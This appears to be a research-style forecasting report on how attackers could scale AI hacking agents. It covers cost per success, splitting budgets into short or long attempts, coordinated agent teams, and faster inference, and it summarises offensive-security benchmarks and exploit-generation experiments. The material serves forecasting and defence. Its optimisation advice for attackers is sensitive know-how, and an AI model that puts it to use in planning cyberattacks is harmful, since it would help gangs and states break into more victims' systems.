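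On easier challenges, a success now costs well under a dollar. In *Beyond Success Rate*, each model had three attempts at each of 39 Cybench challenges, with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. Dividing each model's total cost by its number of successful attempts gives about $0.39 per success for GPT-5.5 and $0.48 for DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model. The study's own figures are three times as high, apparently because the cost of all three rounds was divided by the number of challenges solved in an average round.

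When targets differ, the cost per success rises with each failed attempt on the same target. If an attempt costs $10, the earlier attacker, who faces targets with p at 0.3 on half and zero on the rest, spends $67 per success on first attempts. Each failure is evidence that p is zero for that target, so a second attempt after one failure succeeds only 12% of the time and costs $81 per success. By the tenth attempt, the cost per success is about $860. This gives an extortion gang another reason to move on after each failure, whereas a spy agency with one target may keep paying for attempts that have no chance of working.

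Irregular recommends the measure mainly for attackers like the gang, who can try many systems and lose little when they fail. It fits poorly when a failed attempt alerts the defenders or closes the way in, because the chance of succeeding in the first few attempts then matters more than cost. Irregular also asks evaluators to report how much they spent on challenges that no model solved, since a challenge still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one they abandoned after $2.

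### One long attempt or several short ones?

An attacker can't work out from average success rates alone how best to divide its tokens between short and long attempts. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Twenty-five short attempts use as many tokens as one long one. If each short attempt had an independent 5% chance on every challenge, the formula gives a 72% chance that at least one would succeed (1 − 0.95^25). But if the model always solves one challenge in twenty with 2 million tokens and never solves the others, its average is also 5%, and twenty-five short attempts would still solve only 5% of the challenges. The averages are compatible with any result between 5% and 72%.

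The same problem arises with real data. In *Beyond Success Rate*, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of challenges with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. The higher limit raised the average cost of an attempt from about $0.26 to $0.42. An attacker could instead keep the lower limit and retry each failed challenge once from scratch, which would cost at most $0.45 per challenge on average. The retry would raise the success rate to 94% if every challenge had the same chance of being solved on each attempt, but it would add nothing if the model always failed the same challenges.

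The choice between long and short attempts depends on how much the number of tokens varies between successful runs on the same task. In the AISI paper *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (ICML 2026), Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues studied individual tasks from two agent benchmarks and found that this variation is small on a logarithmic scale. A model's success rate on one task therefore stays low until the token budget reaches a certain size, then climbs steeply. Many such curves, climbing at different budgets, can combine to produce the straight line for a whole suite.

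To see why this matters, suppose that a model always solves a task eventually and that the median run takes 20 million tokens. The table gives the chance of success when the number of tokens needed varies a little or a lot between runs, assuming a log-normal distribution.

| | Two-thirds of runs need 13–30 million | Two-thirds of runs need 2–200 million |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with 50 million tokens | 99% | 65% |
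| 25 attempts with 2 million tokens each | almost 0% | 99% |

Many short attempts work well when the length of a successful run varies widely, because some runs will succeed early. When it varies little, a short attempt stops before the work is done, and restarting loses the progress. Jorgensen and colleagues' finding puts agents closer to the second case. The Last Ones, which takes at least 30 million tokens to complete, fits this pattern. An attacker with 300 million tokens who made thirty attempts of 10 million each should expect to complete nothing. Three attempts of 100 million each, at Mythos Preview's success rate of 60%, would have a 94% chance of at least one success.

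McFadyen and colleagues found a similar threshold outside cybersecurity. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line, ten attempts beat one only when the total budget reached 5–10 million tokens. The threshold was 23–30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of larger software problems, and about 219,000 on the exam questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which require no work in a persistent environment. Splitting the budget also helped newer models less than older ones on all five benchmarks, although the comparison covered only six models. On TerminalBench, splitting the largest budget raised the average score from 65.7% to 72.0% but lowered the score of Opus 4.6. If hacking agents follow the same trend, splitting a fixed budget will help attackers less as models improve.

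These comparisons may be slightly unfair to short attempts, because the scores at small budgets come from the early part of long runs. METR notes that this method is valid only if an agent behaves the same way whatever budget it expects. An agent that knew it had only 2 million tokens might choose a quicker approach. METR considers the size of this effect unclear.

Because the curves are steep, evaluations could also use fewer tokens. The full set of tests that Jorgensen and colleagues describe requires five runs on each of 107 tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens per run, or up to 27 billion tokens in total. They could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens each. But they also found it hard to predict from older models' results which tasks new models would start to solve. A small test may therefore show that a new model is better without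 showing which previously unsolved tasks it can now solve.

### Will tokens replace hackers?

In January 2026, Heelan argued in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that token throughput over time, not the number of hackers employed, will soon limit a state or criminal group's ability to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), break into networks, gain more control over them and stay inside.

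Heelan's evidence comes from an experiment in which he gave agents based on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. He asked them to exploit it in six scenarios with different goals and protections. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in every scenario and Opus 4.5 in all but two. Heelan gave each agent ten runs and allowed 30 million tokens per run, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. The agents solved most of the challenges in under an hour. The hardest took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens. The successful run cost about $50, but four agents were working in parallel, so the total was nearer $150.

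Heelan sets two conditions for a task to become "industrialised" in this way. First, an agent must be able to search for a solution without human help, and be capable enough that more tokens let it explore more of the possibilities. Second, the task must have a fast, accurate and automatic verifier. The first condition keeps p above zero in the formula, and the second lets the attacker recognise a success among many failures. Brown and colleagues measured what happens without a verifier. On a set of mathematics problems, raising attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. When a majority vote or a scoring model had to pick the answer, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Exploits are easy to verify because a test can check whether the program has done something it should never be able to do.

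Irregular's *Offense at Scale* reaches a similar conclusion from the defenders' side. Many organisations rely on what it calls attacker scarcity. A software company with 50 employees is fairly safe from expert hackers mainly because there are few of them and they have more valuable targets. If agents can do the expert steps at low cost, that protection weakens even when a person still directs the operation. This claim needs less evidence than Heelan's because it is more modest, leaving a role for human hackers.

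Heelan says his experiment provides less information about work inside a live network. An attacker can perfect an exploit on its own copy of the software, but moving through someone else's network, keeping access and taking data all require some searching in the real environment, where one wrong action can get the agent thrown out.

A small extension of the formula shows how much the exception matters. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, ends the whole operation with probability d, and otherwise fails harmlessly. However many attempts the attacker is willing to make, its chance of eventual success is

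p ÷ (p + d)

If p and d are both 5%, the chance of breaking in is 50%, and ten times as many tokens won't improve it. A more careful model that halves d raises the chance to 67%. Model intelligence can therefore matter more than throughput to a spy agency with one target. Throughput still determines how many victims a gang has, because the gang could make around ten attempts on each of 1,000 such networks and expect to break into about 500. Heelan's claim is thus much stronger as a prediction of how many systems attackers will break into than of whether they will break into a particular one.

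Later results from cyber ranges only partly address the exception, because evaluators can reset a range after every failure. Heelan instead proposes watching whether companies automate site reliability engineering, the work of keeping their live systems running. One wrong action in this job, such as deleting the main database, can also do permanent damage. When he wrote, he knew of no company that had fully automated this work. If companies begin to sell agents that do it with general-purpose models, he expects the same models to be able to automate much of what hackers do inside a network.

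Heelan's results may also not carry over to larger targets. QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the equivalent parts of Chrome and Firefox and is at most a tenth as complex. Heelan thinks models can probably exploit the larger programs now or will be able to soon, but he says no one can be sure without using the tokens to try. If the number of tokens grew in proportion to the amount of code, his hardest task would take about 500 million tokens on a browser, which many attackers could afford. But the number of tokens might grow faster than that, or p might be zero. The agents in his experiment also relied on known gaps in the protections and didn't find new general ways around them, so any number of attempts could fail against a target without those gaps.

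Heelan asked AI companies to report how many exploits they obtain after spending billions of tokens on hard targets such as Firefox and Linux, even if they find none. These results are hard to compare between models because they depend on the choice of system, the tools and luck, and a disclosed flaw can't serve as a fresh test. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* is meant to solve this by testing models on real software under fixed conditions. Repeated runs on such targets would show whether p is small or zero. Heelan's QuickJS experiment can't show this for larger programs.

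## When does a coordinated team beat the same number of agents working alone?

Agents that work alone can't learn from one another. If one of them finds a working password, the others keep looking for it. A team that exchanges messages avoids that waste, and its members can also split up a large job or check each other's results. But the messages use tokens, and agents may copy each other's mistakes or drop a good idea because the rest of the team disagrees.

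Splitting up a job saves only as much time as the job allows. In the earlier example, a hundred slow agents each needed ten days for a task of 43 million tokens. Suppose that agents have to do a share s of that work in sequence and can spread the rest evenly among N of them. Before counting any messages, the team then needs

10 × (s + (1 − s) ÷ N) days

If s is 20%, a hundred agents finish in just over two days, and no number of agents could finish in less than two. A hundred agents could finish in one day only if s were below about 9%. An intrusion into a single network probably has a larger sequential part than that, since an agent can't explore a machine that nobody has broken into yet. Searching a thousand unrelated programs for flaws has almost no sequential part, but agents working alone can do that just as well. Coordination should help most with jobs in between, where agents can work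 at the same time but one agent's findings change what the others should do.

### The effective number of agents

Copies of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same targets, and reading each other's messages can make them more alike still. The correlation ρ measures how strong this tendency is. It is 0 if one agent's result gives no information about another's, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. When every pair of agents has the same correlation, N agents provide as much independent evidence as

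N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

fully independent ones. A hundred agents with ρ at 0.2 count as about 5 (100 ÷ 20.8 = 4.8). A thousand also count as about 5, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ.

The formula comes from survey statistics, where people from the same village may give similar answers. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies it to language models. It gives the number of independent agents whose average result would vary by chance as much as the average of N correlated agents. This makes it a good guide to votes. If a hundred independent agents are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. With ρ at 0.2, the paper's approximation gives only 67%.

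An attacker with a verifier needs only one success, not a majority. Using the effective number of attempts as N in the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, can therefore overestimate or underestimate the success rate. Both errors occur in the last section's two groups of targets, where p varies around an average of 0.15. When p is 0.3 on half the targets and zero on the rest, ρ is about 0.18, so 100 attempts count as 5.4 independent ones. With the average p, the formula gives success on 59% of targets, but the true figure is 50%. When p is spread evenly from 0 to 0.3, ρ is about 0.06, so 100 attempts count as nearly 15. The formula gives 91%, but the true figure is 97%.

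The agents in both examples never communicate, and their results are correlated only because some targets are harder than others. A forecaster who has already estimated how p varies between targets has accounted for this correlation, and would count it twice by also reducing N. That forecaster needs to reduce N only if results are still correlated on a single target, for instance because the agents copied each other.

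### The Ringelmann law

To predict the effective number for a large team from tests on a small one, a forecaster has to know how ρ changes as the team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna assume that it follows a power law, ρ = c × N^(−β), which gives

effective number ÷ N = 1 ÷ (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

The law is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, whose 1913 rope-pulling data showed that each person contributed less as the group grew. The parameter c sets how correlated the agents are initially, and β sets how quickly that correlation falls as more agents join. The table gives the effective number of agents for three values of β, with c at 0.5.

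| β | What happens in large teams | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hard ceiling at 1 ÷ c | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 (any value between 0 and 1 is similar) | Slow growth, as N^β ÷ c | 2.8 | 6.0 | 11 |
| 1 (or more) | Growth in proportion to N | 6.9 | 67 | 667 |

Most of the tests used open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and one used a model with 32 billion. Teams of up to 30 agents answered two sets of hard multiple-choice questions and a set of arithmetic word problems. Each agent first answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In some teams, the agents saw each other's answers before revising, which Bertalanič and Fortuna call debate. In others, each agent saw only its own previous answer, or answers to unrelated questions.

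Debate led to a hard ceiling on the effective number of independent agents on all three sets. Measured by the variety of their answers, thirty debating agents were equivalent to 1.8 independent ones on the word problems and between 1.1 and 1.2 on the multiple-choice questions. Agents that reconsidered the word problems on their own were equivalent to 6.1, with β at about 0.25, but much of that variety was different wrong answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna counted only whether each agent was right, β fell to almost zero for every arrangement on the word problems, and the ceiling was between 1.1 and 1.4. This second measure is closer to what an attacker cares about, since a variety of failed attempts is no more useful than a single failure.

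Debate didn't make the teams more accurate either. On the word problems, the majority answer was right about 10% of the time before any revision, 28% after the agents reconsidered alone and 26% after they debated. The improvement evidently came from reconsidering, not from the other agents' contributions. Debate also used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens per effective agent. It could also unite a team behind a wrong answer. On the graduate-level science questions, all thirty agents gave the same wrong answer 48% of the time after debate, compared with 11% after they saw answers to unrelated questions.

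The correlation between agents was already 0.96 on one of the multiple-choice sets before they exchanged any messages, mostly because every copy found the same questions easy or hard. Bertalanič and Fortuna adjusted for each question's difficulty to isolate the correlation added by the revisions. On that set, the remaining correlation was 0.74 after debate, 0.33 after the agents reconsidered alone and 0.04 after they saw unrelated answers. So debate itself added a good deal of correlation, which a forecast based only on differences between targets would miss.

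They also derive how fast conformity builds up. Suppose that each agent reads k others in each of t rounds, and that each peer holding the team's most common answer has a chance a of winning the agent over. If the agents mostly agree already, then

ρ ≈ 1 − (1 − ρ₀)(1 − a)^(k × t)

where ρ₀ is the correlation before any messages. Only the product of k and t matters, so reading one agent in each of six rounds should have the same effect as reading two in each of three. On the word problems, these two arrangements produced correlations within 0.05 of each other.

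An attacker could try to reduce conformity by limiting messages, but the formula suggests this would help little if the agents are copies of one model. With ρ₀ at 0.5 and a at 2%, thirty agents that all read one another for two rounds reach a correlation of about 0.85 and count as 1.2 independent agents. If each reads only two others, the correlation is 0.54, but the thirty still count as only 1.8. Using different models does more to lower ρ₀. On one multiple-choice set, teams drawn from three model families of similar size had a ceiling of 1.9 independent agents, compared with 1.2 for copies of a single model.

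The law is useful to forecasters mainly because a test on small teams may be enough to predict the efficiency of larger ones. After fitting it to teams of 2, 3 and 5 agents, Bertalanič and Fortuna predicted the efficiency of teams of 7 to 30 with an average error of 5.5% for their main model and no more than 12% for two others. The second parameter explains only part of this accuracy, since assuming that ρ stays the same at every team size gave an average error of 8.3% for the main model.

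The ceilings probably don't carry over to cyberattacks. The teams had no tools, separate roles or verifier, all of which Bertalanič and Fortuna list as untested. They expect each to reduce the correlation. There are good reasons to agree. A hacking agent gets new evidence from its target at every step, so two agents that start with the same idea may see different results and move on to different ideas. A verifier also prevents a correct minority from being outvoted. Measuring small teams and extrapolating might still work for hacking agents, but a forecaster would have to repeat the fit on hacking tasks and count successes instead of distinct answers.

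### Teams that use tools

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied tasks in which agents use tools and have to react to what happens. They tested 260 combinations of nine models, six benchmarks and five arrangements of agents. One arrangement used a single agent, and another had several agents work alone while a program joined their answers without choosing between them. In the three coordinated arrangements, the agents debated as equals, took orders from an orchestrator (an agent that hands out the work and checks the results), or did some of both.

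The systems had between one and four agents. Kim and colleagues gave a team the same total budget as a single agent, so each member had a smaller budget. The table shows average success rates on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Several agents working alone | Best coordinated team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 66% |
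| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 35% |

Coordinated teams beat agents working alone on all five benchmarks. But a single agent with the whole budget did better than any team on two of them, and only slightly worse on another two. Averaged across all benchmarks and team arrangements, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

The exception was financial analysis, which is easy to divide. One agent could read official filings while another followed the news and a third looked at a company's operations, and then an orchestrator could combine their findings. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences in which each step depended on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. A team would assign one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could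 already see, and would use its budget on unnecessary messages.

The sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, is the closest to hacking. Agents use a computer's command line for tasks that include system administration and security. A single agent succeeded 34.4% of the time, several agents working alone 35.0%, and a team with an orchestrator 27.8%. Each combination covered 20 tasks, so the first two figures are effectively equal.

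### Can a formula pick the right arrangement?

Kim and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts performance from the model's general capability score, the numbers of tools and agents, how well a single agent does, and several measures of coordination, such as how many messages the agents exchange. In cross-validation, it explained about 37% of the variation in results left out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). A simpler formula with only capability, tools and agents reached 0.360, so the sixteen extra parameters added almost nothing to the prediction of absolute performance. Both formulas left most of the variation unexplained.

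The full formula identified the best arrangement for 87% of held-out combinations, compared with 54% for a formula based on capability alone and 20% for a random choice. This may help someone design a team, but it is less useful for estimating how likely the team is to succeed.

The number of agents had no clear effect of its own, but it did interact with the strength of the single agent. In the formula's standardised units, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

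0.040 − 0.236 × (single-agent performance)

This turns negative when single-agent performance is 0.17 standard deviations above the average, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that level, they expect additional agents to do more harm than good, because there is less to gain and the overhead of coordination stays the same. The general pattern of falling returns is more believable than the exact threshold, which is doubtful because the 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The threshold also fits the benchmarks only roughly. Debating teams did slightly better than single agents on the office tasks, even though single agents scored 63%, and an orchestrator made results worse on Terminal-Bench, where single agents scored only 34%.

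Kim and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their further conclusion that coordination is especially wasteful on tasks with many tools. The conclusion would matter for hacking if correct, since hacking can involve dozens of tools. They cite a negative interaction between efficiency (success relative to the number of turns used) and the number of tools. But single agents are the most efficient arrangement, so taken by itself a negative interaction means that single agents' advantage shrinks as tools are added. A more direct measure, the interaction between extra computation and tools, is in the direction they expect but isn't statistically significant. On the office tasks, which had the most tools at 16, teams' results ranged from 11% worse than a single agent's to 6% better. Teams fell much further behind single agents in Minecraft, which had few tools but required steps in a strict order.

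### Teams of hacking agents

David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, made a similar comparison for hacking. They tested five agent arrangements, each with three models, on 10 small web services and 10 small compiled C programs. Each program had one security flaw. Every combination of arrangement and model attacked each program once with access to its source code and once without, for a total of 600 runs. A run counted as a validated detection if the agents named the right kind of flaw and an automatic check confirmed that they could exploit it.

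| Arrangement | Validated detections | With source code | Without source code | Cost per validated detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50.8% | 68.3% | 33.3% | $0.058 |
| Three agents working alone | 64.2% | 75.0% | 53.3% | $0.143 |
| Three agents that vote | 45.8% | 66.7% | 25.0% | $0.212 |
| Planner with specialists | 36.7% | 53.3% | 20.0% | $0.115 |
| Hybrid with two branches | 51.7% | 71.7% | 31.7% | $0.155 |

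Three agents working separately did best, and no coordinated team was clearly better than a single agent. The single agent was the cheapest per detection and the fastest, with a median of 53 seconds to its first validated detection, compared with 112 seconds for the three separate agents.

Three agents still did much worse than three independent runs would have if each had the same 50.8% chance of success. At least one of those runs would succeed 88% of the time, whereas the three agents succeeded 64.2% of the time, which is what about 1.4 such runs would achieve. The three agents matched 1.9 runs without source code, where single agents were weaker, but only 1.2 with it. They fell short partly because no arrangement achieved a validated detection on four of the C programs with any model, although agents with the source code often named the right kind of flaw.

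In 120 runs each, the single agent made 61 validated detections for about $3.50, and the three agents working alone made 77 for about $11. The 16 additional detections cost around $0.47 each, eight times the single agent's average. That could be acceptable to a spy agency with one target, but not to an extortion gang that can attack many others instead.

The coordinated teams in David and Gervais's study may have lost simply because they tested fewer ideas. A single agent listed possible flaws and tried each in turn until one worked. The planner also made a list, but its team tried only the first item, and the voting agents tried only their top choice and one alternative. Team members also had almost no opportunity to share findings while they worked, and the targets were only 15 to 44 lines of code, which left little work to divide. The study shows that these forms of coordination are poor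 value on small targets, but a team that shares findings during a long intrusion could do much better.

### Passing findings along a chain

*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does share findings. The researchers placed 40 vulnerable web services in one environment and had agents work on several services at once. Each service got a chain of agents. When one agent stalled or used up its budget, a supervisor summarised what that agent had found and what had failed, then gave the next agent a more specific task.

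The system used an average of 1.2 to 1.9 agents on the services it solved and 3.8 to 9.3 on those it gave up on, depending on the model and budget. Individual agents also ran for longer on the solved services. Rani and colleagues conclude that success depends more on one agent's continuous reasoning than on extra agents, but these figures can't show this. The system adds an agent only after the previous one has failed, so it would use the most agents on the hardest services even if every handover helped.

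The study's comparison of budgets gives somewhat better evidence. Opus 4.5 solved 10 of the 40 services with up to ten agents on small budgets, and 15 with up to four agents on larger budgets. GPT-5.2 solved 25 and 24, respectively. The Opus results fit the idea that fewer, longer attempts are better, but a difference of five services could easily be chance, and GPT-5.2 showed no such effect. These rates are far above those in the study's main test, where GPT-5.2 retrieved only 7 correct flags, so they are more useful for comparing budgets than for judging the models' capability.

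In one example of a handover, five agents in a row failed to solve a service, but each learned more about how it responded, and the sixth succeeded by following a suggestion that came from the earlier failures. The whole chain cost about $4. Rani and colleagues say that no single agent could have solved the service on its reduced budget, but they did not give one agent the full $4. Such an agent would have had the same findings in its own history, without needing a summary.

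The best-known claim for hacking teams dates from 2024, when Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues reported that a hierarchical team, in which a planning agent sent out specialists, did up to 4.3 times better than earlier systems at exploiting flaws that nobody had described to it. That ratio shouldn't be used in a forecast for current models, because the models of that time were much weaker and a large ratio is easier to achieve from a low starting point. David and Gervais also point out that earlier hacking systems each came with one fixed arrangement, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the extra agents from that of everything else.

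### Why working alone came last in one study and first in the other

In both the general and cyber results, extra agents help most when a single agent is weak. Kim and colleagues found this across their benchmarks. In David and Gervais's study, three agents working independently beat a single agent by 20 percentage points without source code, but by only about 7 with it. Central control also did badly on both sets of tasks that resembled hacking, Terminal-Bench and the 20 vulnerable programs.

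The two studies disagree about agents that work alone. In Kim and colleagues' study, these agents did worse than every coordinated team on the five general benchmarks in the earlier table. In David and Gervais's study, they did better than every coordinated team at hacking. The most likely explanation is that only David and Gervais checked the agents' results automatically. They kept the best result that passed, so only one of the three agents had to succeed. Kim and colleagues joined the agents' answers together without checking them, so one agent's mistake could spoil another's good work. The budgets also differed. Kim and colleagues divided a fixed budget among the agents, while David and Gervais gave each agent a full run, so the three together cost about three times as much as a single agent.

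A fair comparison gives the team and the lone agents the same number of tokens. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a team with an orchestrator used 3.85 times as many tokens as a single agent (285% more). An attacker could instead spend those tokens on nearly four separate attempts. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, at least one will succeed 75% of the time, and the team has to do better than that. If each has a 1% chance, the team only has to beat 4%. The overhead was measured on small teams doing general tasks and may be quite different for hacking, but the same comparison works for any overhead. Coordination is therefore hard to justify against targets that lone agents can already break into fairly often. A spy agency whose target defeats every lone agent gives up much less by trying a team, because more separate attempts would probably fail too.

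## What does faster inference change, and what does it cost in agents?

An attacker can also spend its budget on making each agent faster. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a service that runs the same model at up to 2.5 times the usual output speed, with no change in its capabilities. A faster agent therefore has the same chance of success with a given token budget but finishes sooner. In exchange, the attacker gives up total throughput, because the same hardware produces fewer tokens when it serves a few users quickly than when it serves many users slowly.

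### Why speed costs throughput

To write each token, a chip has to move the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the model, from its memory to its processors. When the chip serves a single user, this takes far longer than the arithmetic. Providers therefore process many users' requests in a batch, so that moving the parameters once serves all of them. Goedecke compares this to a bus that waits to fill up before leaving. It carries far more people than a bus that leaves with one passenger, but the first person to board has to wait.

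Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the trade-off between inference speed and number of users for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. If each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, the arithmetic takes 1.5 milliseconds per user. Moving the parameters takes 869 milliseconds however many users there are, and moving the users' caches adds 0.5 milliseconds per user. The rack does the arithmetic and moves the data at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the total time. On these ideal figures, total output rises until about 870 users share the rack, and after that each extra user only slows down the others.

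Real racks are slower. After comparing its formula with 111 measured runs, Epoch AI estimated that they reach 65% of the theoretical speed for arithmetic and 30% for moving data, and lose another 5 milliseconds on every token. With those corrections, the time in milliseconds for every user to receive 1,000 tokens is roughly

5,000 + max(1.5u ÷ 0.65, (869 + 0.5u) ÷ 0.3)

The table applies this formula to one rack.

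| Users sharing the rack | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 36 | 356,000 |
| 2,000 | 89 | 178,000 |
| 1,000 | 105 | 105,000 |
| 100 | 124 | 12,400 |

If each user is an agent, the first column is N and the second is v. Going from 10,000 agents to 2,000 makes each one 2.5 times faster and halves the total output. Going from 1,000 to 100 makes each agent only 19% faster and cuts the total by almost nine-tenths. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can therefore get a moderate increase in speed for a relatively small loss of total output, but giving up more agents soon adds little speed.

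The same hardware can serve fewer agents when they have long histories. When Epoch AI raised the input from 8,000 tokens to 25,000, the ideal limit fell from about 870 users to 130. With 128,000 tokens of input, its estimate of how much all the world's racks of this generation could generate together fell from 20 billion tokens per second to 500 million. The calculation processes each request's input from scratch, but agents can reuse most of theirs from a cache, so the loss for agents is probably smaller.

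Adding chips doesn't remove the limit on speed. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple formula for the time per token when n chips share the work on one model. For Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, on Nvidia's older H100 chips, it comes to about

0.64 × (√n − 1) + 42 ÷ n milliseconds

The first term is the time the chips spend waiting for messages from one another, which grows as chips are added. The second is the time to read the parameters, which shrinks as more chips share the reading. Eight chips produce about 155 tokens per second for each user, 26 produce the maximum of 234, and 100 produce about 162. An attacker with 26 chips could instead run three groups of eight, which would serve three times as many agents at two-thirds of the speed.

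Larger models are also slower. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's work, reports that speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast. This applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Different hardware can raise the maximum speed considerably. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second.

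### From a budget to a number of agents

Most attackers who rent a model see this trade-off only as a price. At standard speed, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 and $40. Fast mode doubles the prices for both models.

An agent that writes v tokens per second without pause, at a price of c dollars per million, costs 0.0036 × v × c dollars an hour. An hourly budget of M dollars therefore pays for

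N = M ÷ (0.0036 × v × c)

agents. The table uses a budget of $360 an hour and counts only written tokens. It assumes that Opus 5.5 writes 50 tokens per second at standard speed, close to the 52.8 that *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives for its predecessor, Opus 5. The figures for GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, a fast version of OpenAI's flagship model, come from IT之家's *最高每秒 300 个词元* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news site.

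| Service | Tokens per second for each agent | Price per million written | Cost per agent-hour | Agents for $360 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, standard | 50 | $20 | $3.60 | 100 |
| Opus 5.5, fast | 125 | $40 | $18 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | 300 | $300 | $324 | 1 |

Fast mode makes Opus 5.5 agents 2.5 times faster but leaves the attacker with a fifth as many. The number of agents falls by more than the price rises because each agent also uses more tokens per second. Total throughput only halves, from 5,000 to 2,500 tokens per second. The fivefold drop in agents matches the drop from 10,000 users to 2,000 on Epoch AI's rack. Goedecke is fairly confident that fast mode works by using small batches, but Anthropic hasn't published how it works, so the match could be a coincidence. Astra is a different model, so its price reflects more than speed.

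An attacker with a fixed budget and no limit on how many agents it runs at once gives up fewer attempts for faster inference. If the price doubles, the same money pays for half as many attempts, not a fifth as many. To estimate how many agents an attacker gives up for speed, a forecaster therefore has to know whether money, hardware or the provider's rate limits constrain the attacker. Anthropic sets a separate rate limit for fast mode, so even a rich attacker may be unable to run many fast agents from one account.

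The price of speed is also changing quickly. When Anthropic introduced fast mode for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it cost six times the standard price for the same 2.5-fold increase in speed (Willison, 2026). At that price, a given hourly budget bought one-fifteenth as many fast agents as standard ones. Within the year the ratio had risen to one-fifth, so a forecast based on the February price would have underestimated the number of fast agents by a factor of three.

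### Amdahl's law

An agent doesn't spend all its time writing. It also waits for tools to finish, for files to arrive and for its provider to process new input. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If the model accounts for a share f of the total time and becomes k times faster, the whole operation becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k)

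times faster. Take an operation that lasts ten hours, of which the model is working for eight. Tenfold faster inference cuts those eight hours to 48 minutes, but the other two hours remain. The operation now takes 2.8 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even an infinitely fast model would still leave two hours, so no increase in speed can make this operation more than five times faster.

| Share of time outside the model | 2.5 times faster inference | 10 times faster inference | Unlimited speed |
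|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Advertised speeds make it easy to overlook the time an agent spends outside the model. Anthropic's 2.5-times speedup applies to the rate at which the model writes, not to the wait before the first token. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* makes a similar point about OpenAI's figures, since a user also waits for the model to process its input and for tools and outside systems to respond. If an agent waits one second for the first token, writes for five seconds and then runs a tool for four, fast mode cuts the writing to two seconds and the whole step from ten seconds to seven. The attacker then pays twice as much for an agent that is about 1.4 times faster.

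A forecaster therefore needs to measure f on real operations, and it will differ between stages. Studying stolen source code is nearly all model time, while scanning a large network is mostly waiting. The model's share of the time also falls as v rises. In the ten-hour example, it is only 29% of the shortened operation after a tenfold increase in speed. A second tenfold increase would save less than 45 minutes, so faster tools would then help the attacker more than a faster model.

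### Delays that tokens cannot shorten

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) lists parts of an attack that AI may not be able to speed up much. Attackers already automate their scans of networks and directories. A phishing message works only when someone reads it and responds, which may take hours. The speed of the connection limits how fast files can leave a network. Copying a terabyte takes at least 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second and 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. Encrypting a disk takes the same time whether an AI or a person gives the command.

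Some delays are deliberate. Lohn points out that attackers often go slowly to avoid setting off alerts. An agent that limits itself to one action every ten minutes takes ten hours to complete 60 actions. If each action needs 30 seconds of model time, even an infinitely fast model would save no time, because the agent would wait longer before acting. Defenders can also impose delays by requiring a person to approve risky actions, limiting the rate of transfers or locking accounts after failed logins.

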